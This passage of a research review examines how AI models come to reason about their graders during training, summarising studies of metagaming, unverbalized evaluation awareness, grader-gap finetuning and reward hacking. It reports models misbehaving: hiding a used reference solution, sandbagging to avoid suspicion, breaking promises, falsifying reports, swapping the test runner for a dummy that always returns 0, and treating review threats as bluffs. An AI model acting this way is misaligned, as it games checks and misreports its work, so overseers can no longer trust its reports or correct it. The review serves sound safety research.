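The reasoning had a sensible basis, since these are ordinary tasks and a program or another model does judge the result. But Anthropic found it concerning because it implied that the model cared more about appearing to succeed than about succeeding. The final model showed no clear cases of such open reasoning, so such talk can also become less common during training.

### Which graders get the attention

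Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, distinguishes two kinds of grader awareness. Awareness is *nominal* when the model merely notes that a grader exists, and *exploitative* when the model considers how the grader will interpret an action and adapts the action accordingly. Most of the grader awareness Anthropic found was nominal.

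The company had sorted its coding environments (sets of training tasks with their graders) by how easily a model could exploit another model's judgment of its work. Both kinds of awareness were considerably more common in the high-risk group, and exploitative awareness occurred almost only there. Over training, nominal awareness, exploitative awareness and written references to nonexistent instructions all increased, again mainly in the high-risk group. Nominal awareness grew more than exploitative awareness. These measurements come from a version of the model that differs in important ways from the one Anthropic released.

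This is some of the best evidence that reward contributed to an increase. The same model trained on both groups of tasks, so earlier examples can't easily explain why awareness grew mostly in one of them. Drift wouldn't obviously favor the high-risk group either, but grading would, because a program that runs tests mostly checks what the task asks for, while a model that judges another model's behavior may reward things the prompt doesn't mention.

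The evidence supports a narrower claim because the environments where awareness grew most use graders that score the model's behavior, including how it presents its work, so they teach some conduct along with coding. Awareness grew much less in environments at lower risk of exploitation. The o3 run seems to show a broader effect, since the model considered hidden tests and monitors as well as models that might judge it. A reader of the Olmo 3 study suggested that some graders accept only some valid solutions, so the model has to guess which form will pass. This could also apply when the grader is a program.

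Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, during training, the models showed written awareness of graders more often in agentic coding environments than in alignment environments. On matched coding tasks, they did so about as often as Claude Opus 5. If the models had learned to think about graders mainly from alignment training, we might expect more of this awareness in the alignment environments. But coding tasks often come with visible tests, which could prompt the models to think about graders more often, wherever they learned to do so.

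Models' awareness of tests and graders depends partly on the setting. Anthropic found little grader awareness when employees used Mythos 5 for real coding work. For Mythos Preview, researchers looked for internal signs of evaluation awareness in about 2,700 turns of real coding sessions and found them in seven. In simulated conversations designed to test the model's conduct, 7.6% of turns showed some evaluation awareness, which the model mostly didn't put in writing. But editing Mythos 5's training prompts to look more like real use reduced grader awareness only modestly, so the models must respond to other cues as well.

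The number of training runs that showed an increase is only weak evidence against random drift. Written reasoning about tests or graders increased in the o3 run, in later runs at OpenAI, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, in Claude Opus 4.5 and in the early version of Mythos 5, while open talk about graders declined in Opus 4.8. If OpenAI's later runs count as one, five of six runs showed an increase. If increases and decreases were equally likely, at least five of six runs would show an increase about 11% of the time, and developers are probably more likely to report an increase than no change. The differences between tasks within a run, such as o3's incentive test and Mythos 5's two groups of environments, are harder to attribute to chance.

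### What models leave unwritten

Most of these measurements rely on what a model writes, which can change with either factor in the product above. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 writes about evaluations significantly more than earlier models. This could be because it recognizes more tests, or because it is more likely to mention a test when it recognizes one.

The table compares o3 at the end of its capability run with the model OpenAI released, which had also gone through safety training.

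| Alignment test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misbehavior before | Misbehavior after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Doing badly to avoid a penalty | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

On the log test, the model may have come to behave well for good reasons and stopped thinking about graders, or it may have learned to leave such thoughts out of its reasoning. OpenAI couldn't yet tell which. On a third test, an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%, so the effect of safety training on metagaming varies by test.

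Even when a model writes about graders, its words can be hard to recognize. Over the o3 run, the model increasingly used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" to refer to oversight outside the scenario, and researchers had to read many transcripts by hand to notice. A search for "test" or "grader" would have missed these references. Schoen also warned against drawing a single explanation of the model's actions from a long, tangled chain of thought, because several incompatible explanations may fit it.

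A model can also suspect a test out of ignorance. Hobbhahn describes models so confused about the date that accurate details made a test look fake to them. Apollo Research once built a test around the successor to a model in OpenAI's o4-mini series. The model did not believe that anything called o4 existed, so the researchers had to change the setup. A model like this may mention tests often because it knows too little about its own situation.

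Other experiments find that awareness of a test can affect models' behavior even when they don't mention it. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use Python type hints more often in contexts that look like tests. They then resampled the models' reasoning until they could no longer detect any mention of a test. A Nemotron model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in the test-like contexts, and a smaller Qwen model used them 65.3 points more often. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites research in which fine-tuning on synthetic documents about the design of evaluations made models score as safer on safety tests, although the models never wrote that they were being tested.

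When a model remarks that it is being tested, the remark may influence what it does next or may have little effect. The same paper cites a study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which such remarks had only a limited effect on how open reasoning models behaved on benchmarks. But Aranguri and Bloom found that they raised refusal rates in the model Kimi K2.5.

Measures of internal activity avoid some of these problems but don't agree well with one another. For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared the autoencoder's descriptions, the results of simpler probes, and the model's answers when asked directly whether it had been in a test, and found only weak correlations among the three. On grader awareness, the probe results were broadly consistent with the autoencoder's, but another standard tool for finding concepts in a network failed to detect it. The chain-of-thought monitor flagged far fewer episodes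 than the autoencoder did.

OpenAI warns that trying to train this reasoning away, by training against either the chain of thought or probes of a model's internal activity, may make the model better at avoiding detection. The company is therefore using its models' current written reasoning to check candidate detection methods while researchers can still read it.

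## Whether knowing about the grader itself raises reward

Models may reason more about graders as training goes on because the reasoning earns reward, or because it accompanies something else that does. Counting how often they do it doesn't show which explanation is right. To find out, researchers have to change what a model knows or believes about its grader, or stop it from using that knowledge, and measure the effect on its behavior and reward. Several groups have done parts of this since 2025, mostly to find out whether models try to please their graders.

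### What a model can do with the knowledge

Suppose a task asks for a program that lists a company's customers, without specifying the order. Most people would accept any order, but the hidden tests accept only one. A model that knows how people usually write such tests is more likely to pass, because that knowledge helps it work out what a vague task requires.

Knowing that hidden tests exist can also make a model more careful. For example, it may check how its program handles an empty file, even though no visible test includes one. Developers would presumably welcome both uses of this knowledge.

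They would be less happy with a model that exploits a gap between the task and the grader. Anthropic describes a coding agent that found a finished reference solution in its repository's history. The task didn't forbid looking there, but the agent used the solution and didn't mention it in its final report. Højmark and colleagues cite a more elaborate case from METR, an evaluation group that tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. The model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests.

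In the invented example below, the grader's criteria differ from the stated task in one case out of ten, and knowing about the grader raises reward only in those cases.

| | Share of tasks | Success without the knowledge | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader checks what the task asks for | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Grader departs from the task | 10% | 30% | 80% |
| Average | | 66% | 71% |

The reward gain is 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.05. The gain would be zero if the grader never departed from the task and every task made clear what counted as success.

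The gain also shrinks if a fixed habit earns some of the same reward, as when a model learned to append units to its answers because its grader happened to favor them. If habits like that could raise success on the divergent tasks to 60%, knowing about the grader would add only 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.02. Knowing about the grader earns more than a habit only if graders differ from task to task and the model can tell which one it faces.

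Carefulness is especially easy to turn into a habit, since a model that checks its work every time doesn't need to know whether hidden tests exist. As with searches, knowing when to check helps only if needless checking lowers reward.

Thinking about graders may also lower reward. In the table's example, a drop of about 5.6 points in success on the other 90% of tasks would cancel the whole gain. Højmark and colleagues mention a Claude model that got unauthorized access to a task's correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score might look suspicious.

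### Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs

When a grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that tries to please the grader and one that tries to serve the developer behave identically. Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to tell them apart called contrastive synthetic document finetuning. In one of their tests, it works as follows:

1. The researchers describe an invented world in which OpenAI's coding grader gives higher scores to list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer explicit loops. They also describe the reverse world.
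2. A language model expands each preference into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, style guides and academic papers. The documents cover what graders and users prefer but never how AI models behave, so a model can't simply imitate an AI it has read about.
3. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on each world, with equal amounts of text about the grader and about users.
4. Both copies write programs for tasks that mention neither preference, and the researchers record how often each copy uses comprehensions.

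Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call the difference between the copies the grader gap:

grader gap = R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions),

where R is the share of programs that use comprehensions. If the first copy uses them in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favor. A negative gap means that the model sides with users. A gap near zero is harder to interpret, because the model may be ignoring both or giving them equal weight.

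The researchers added the opposing authority after simpler tests failed. When the documents covered only one authority, models changed their behavior by about the same amount regardless of which one it was. One model, which the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law favored comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law and switched to comprehensions. A model that wants to serve its users could similarly infer that users like whatever the grader likes, but not when it has learned that users and the grader disagree.

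Stating the preferences in the prompt would be much easier, but models often recognize such prompts as tests. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote its code the way the user preferred. Another model followed the user's preference because it thought graders would reward that.

For most comparisons, the researchers convert the rates to log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, before subtracting. Otherwise, a model that already uses comprehensions 95% of the time could show only a small increase. On the log-odds scale, an increase from 95% to 98% is about as large as one from 50% to 73%.

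To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method always correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, which had to overcome the original model's leaning toward the grader. That is plausible, but it also means that the method can miss a weak preference.

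### How the gap changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints from o3's capabilities-focused reinforcement learning, during which metagaming also increased. They used three coding style choices with no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and handling errors or stopping at once. The competing authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and invented EU regulations. Testing every pair of authorities in both directions on each choice required 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint.

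The gap in the grader's favor, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever authority opposed the grader. The gaps between the other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little.

That comparison is meant to rule out that later checkpoints simply respond more to whatever they have read about authorities, but it doesn't fully do so. A model that gives users and leadership equal weight will show no gap between them, however well it has absorbed the documents, while better absorption would increase even a slight early preference for the grader. The researchers examined this explanation separately, along with longer reasoning and several others, and concluded that none adequately explains the growth.

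The growth was clear on short Python problems but smaller and less certain on programming exercises where the model worked as an agent. This counts slightly against the idea that o3 learned to follow graders because doing so earned reward on coding tasks, since we might then expect the effect to be strongest on realistic coding work. But the researchers also found that models sometimes fail to recall the documents in complex environments, which could hide an effect.

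Another version of the experiment had higher stakes. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. In the test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, then finds that it can't complete its coding task without the tool. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

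| o3 checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it read any of the documents, so the belief that the grader rewards honesty caused most of the effect. This would make sense if the model already assumed that its grader rewards finished tasks, a reasonable conclusion to draw from training on code. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats broken commitments as serious failures. It then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, which would fail if it kept its promise, and broke the promise.

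A second honesty test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator, had the same pattern. The gap was small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

These results are also some of the better evidence that o3 had self-locating knowledge of its grader. The documents describe graders in general terms, and the tasks don't mention them, so to act on the documents, the model has to connect those graders with its current task. In another transcript, it made this connection explicitly, reasoning that the conversation might be part of reinforcement learning and that single quotation marks would therefore score well.

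### From following the grader to earning reward

The clearest link between reward and the grader gap comes from two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, trained on coding tasks. Unit tests decided the reward, and both models learned to pass by changing the test files. Højmark and colleagues measured the grader gap before and after this training, using comprehensions on short Python problems and averaging over the three opposing authorities:

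| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Changing test files is unrelated to comprehensions, and the documents never mention the tricks these models had learned. Training that rewarded one way of exploiting a grader seems to have made the models more responsive to what graders reward in general. The difference in size also matches Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had internalized the training more.

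Even so, the grader gap measures how much behavior follows beliefs about the grader, and following those beliefs may not have raised reward during training. The beliefs are false, and the tests don't reward models for acting on them. Reinforcement learning could have made the models more responsive to graders because responsiveness raised reward. The responsiveness could also be a by-product, for example if a model learns to finish tasks by any means and then treats any information about success as important.

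The gap can also understate how much a model knows about its grader. A model that understood its grader perfectly but always did what the user wanted would show a gap in the user's favor. Knowing about the grader might still have earned that model reward in training by helping it interpret vague requests, without teaching it to side with the grader when the grader's criteria conflicted with what the user wanted.

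The o3 result comes from a single training run, and the method assumes that fine-tuning on the documents changes only the beliefs it targets. Højmark and colleagues didn't broadly compare the original and fine-tuned models on unrelated tasks.

### Odd and even numbers

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) describes a much simpler test of o3, in which the user's instruction conflicts with the reward. In one variant, the user asks for a random odd number, but a block of what looks like stray metadata indicates that a grader rewards even numbers. A late checkpoint decided to satisfy the grader and answered 4.

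o3 often correctly identified an alignment test, reasoned at length and then misbehaved anyway. This was puzzling because researchers had first thought the model was trying to work out whether its situation was real. The test grew out of that puzzle. It asks for a number, so there is nothing for the model to judge as real or fake.

An obvious objection is that any strange detail in such a short prompt looks important, so a model might follow it without caring about reward. The researchers therefore varied the prompt and compared an early checkpoint, a late one and the version of o3 that OpenAI released:

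- *The name of the field.* The model did not follow the hint when the field had a name such as "cost" or "loss". Over training, it increasingly followed hints labeled "score" or "grade".
- *The wording of the instruction.* Rewording changed the results a good deal, but the late checkpoint consistently followed the hint more often than the other two versions.
- *The difficulty of the hint.* The researchers wrote the hint in an obscure programming language that is notoriously hard to read. The late checkpoint decoded it by reasoning alone and then followed it.
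- *Explicit prohibitions.* The prompt stated that following the hint would be misaligned, and then, more and more emphatically, that the developers didn't want it. The late checkpoint still followed the hint some of the time.
- *Threats of review.* Telling the model that people would read its reasoning if it disobeyed did not stop it entirely. It sometimes decided that the threat was a bluff, since nobody could review so much data.

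The field names are the most informative control because they change what the hint means but keep it just as noticeable. Given the prohibitions, confusion about the request is an unlikely explanation.

Because the prompt tells the model about the grader, the test shows that the model increasingly tends to act on such facts, but not that it knows more of them. The test also doesn't show where this tendency came from. Successful cheating was very rare in o3's training tasks, so reward for exploiting graders is not an obvious source. Perhaps working out what a grader would reward earned more reward on vague tasks, where it didn't conflict with anything the user had asked for, and the model then carried the habit over to tasks where it did.

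The released version of o3 followed the hint less often, so later safety training reduced the tendency or hid it. If thinking about graders had been essential to o3's skill, removing the habit should have made o3 less capable, but this environment can't test that because picking a number takes no skill.

### Suppressing the knowledge after training

Anthropic's experiment on a version of Claude Mythos 5 comes closer to measuring the effect on reward. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of being graded, its reward for behavior fell.

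The researchers found the representation by comparing the model's internal activity at the end of two short prompts. One said only that the assistant was writing code, and the other added that this was happening in training and would be graded. Two other comparisons used prompts in which the assistant was exploiting a judge. The researchers then pushed the model's activity away from the graded version at every layer, gently enough that its output stayed coherent. Reward fell most with the most specific comparison, in which the assistant used a style that exploits a judge.

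This is causal evidence, but it may overstate how much the knowledge raises reward, because the model learned its habits with the knowledge available. A model that never had it might have learned to flag minor decisions as judgment calls simply because attempts that did so scored better. In the earlier example, suppose suppression lowers average reward from 0.71 to 0.66, but a model trained from the start without the knowledge would reach 0.70. The experiment would suggest a gain of 0.05 when the true gain was 0.01.

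The intervention may also suppress a writing style along with knowledge of the grader. The comparison with the largest effect involves both a judge and a particular style, so pushing the model away from it could make the model use that style less. The model would then earn less reward for the style even if its beliefs about the grader had no effect.

When Anthropic edited training prompts to look more like real use, the same habits became less common and reward fell, but grader awareness declined only modestly. Some of these habits may therefore raise reward even when the model isn't thinking about a grader.

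Even if the fall in reward is real, it is weak evidence about whether knowing about the grader helps a model write working code. The graders on these tasks also score presentation, and the researchers noticed little effect on how the model solved the problems.

### Telling a model that hacks exist

Other experiments have given models knowledge that they could use to exploit a grader. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on invented documents about reward hacks, which are ways to score well without doing the task as intended, and then ran reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training. According to Golechha, Black and Bloom in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, the main finding was that models that discovered hacks in this training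 later misbehaved in unrelated situations.

The documents are more relevant than the misbehavior to whether knowing about the grader raises reward. Yudelson and Ivanov write in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that Anthropic reportedly had a very hard time getting Claude to discover hacks without either documents or a prompt. The hacks would presumably have earned just as much reward without this help, but the model almost never tried them. The documents raised q, the share of attempts that try a hack, in the formula for training's push, q(1 − q)(p₁ − p₀). If they raised it from one in 10,000 to one in 20, for example, the initial push would be about 475 times as strong.

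EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports a similar result for open models. On about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for hacks.

Yudelson and Ivanov trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks with deliberate weaknesses and never told them that hacks existed. Both models still found their first hacks fairly easily, though the researchers had chosen the order of the tasks to encourage this. Before hacking, gpt-oss-120b often wrote something like "let's cheat".

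The model also found a hack that the researchers had tried to rule out. They had varied the tests so that no single trick would work everywhere, but every test ran as a command that reported success by returning the code 0. The model replaced the program that runs these commands with a dummy that always returned 0. This trick relied on knowing how the grader works, and it earned reward on tasks with very different tests.

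Partway through training, Yudelson and Ivanov also told the models in very strong terms never to hack. Reward dropped for a while as the models obeyed, then rose again as they returned to hacking. This shows that hacking was raising reward on these tasks, but the models may not have needed to keep thinking about the grader, since a hack can become a habit once a model has found it.

The models' behavior on new tasks suggests that they had mostly learned such habits. In a maze task, they could have searched the computer for the file that calculated the reward and found a weakness in it. They rarely looked, but when they did, they exploited it successfully. In a number-guessing task, they took the best-rewarded action if they came across it, but they seldom explored enough to find it.

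Yudelson and Ivanov think their training would have highly rewarded a general drive to seek reward, but they are fairly certain that the models didn't acquire one. They believe the models learned a set of tricks instead. A slight length penalty may have discouraged exploration, and longer training might have changed the outcome. Still, the result counts against assuming that a model will learn to investigate its grader whenever doing so would raise its reward.

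### Training Opus 4.8 on real hacks

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes an experiment with a different result. Researchers trained an early reinforcement learning checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 on a large and varied set of real reward hacks. The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, took whatever actions it believed would earn a high reward on the current task, including harmful or deceptive ones. It also showed significantly more awareness of graders and evaluations.

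The experiment effectively increases the share of tasks on which the grader departs from what the developer wants. If that share rose from 10% to 100% in the first example above, the reward gain from knowing about the grader would rise from 0.05 to 0.5. The incentive view predicts the observed increase in awareness. But because the researchers selected the tasks for their flaws, the result is better evidence of what flawed tasks reward than of how common such tasks are in ordinary training.

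Hacker-Opus did not seem to become more self-aware in every way. It hacked readily but showed no sign of knowing that it tended to do so. This makes sense because knowing what a grader will accept can help a model hack, while being able to describe its own habits does not raise its reward.

Its behavior also depended on the setting. It appeared aligned where nothing suggested reward or grading, or where the best-rewarded action was also the one a well-behaved model would choose. A fixed set of tricks can't easily explain why a model would act on its beliefs about reward in this way. The difference from Yudelson and Ivanov's models may come from the more capable starting model or the more realistic tasks, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell.

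### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares the same training run with and without knowledge of the grader, as the definition of reward gain requires. To do so, researchers would train two copies of a model from the same checkpoint, on the same tasks and with the same graders, but let only one copy use what it knows about graders. The gain would be the difference in average reward between the copies once both had stopped improving.

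Keeping the knowledge from the second copy would be difficult, because a coding model needs much of what it reads about software testing. Suppressing the internal representation throughout training is more practical, but the model might learn to represent graders in another way. The grader gap could help detect this, because if the suppression were working, the second copy should respond little to new beliefs about what its grader prefers. A third copy, in which researchers suppressed something unrelated, would show how much the interference itself reduces reward.

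The results would also have to be reported separately for clear tasks, vague tasks and tasks where the grader rewards something other than what was requested. A gain on vague tasks would mean that knowing about graders is part of being good at the work, and the model would lose some skill if developers removed that knowledge. If the gain came only from tasks where the grader departs from the request, developers could reduce it by fixing the graders.

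A version that needs fewer resources would vary the grader and leave the model's existing knowledge unchanged. Suppose that tests alone determine the reward on half the tasks, while on the other half a judge also rewards brief code. Only one copy of the model learns from its prompt which grader it has.

| Average reward | Tests alone | Tests and judge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes brief code | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
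| Always writes long code | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Knows the grader and adapts | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Knowing the grader raises reward by 0.05 here, because the best fixed habit, always writing brief code, already earns 0.75. If the prompt didn't identify the grader, a model would have to guess it from the task. If the model acted on every guess and was equally accurate for both graders, it would have to guess right more than 83% of the time to earn more than it would by always writing brief code.
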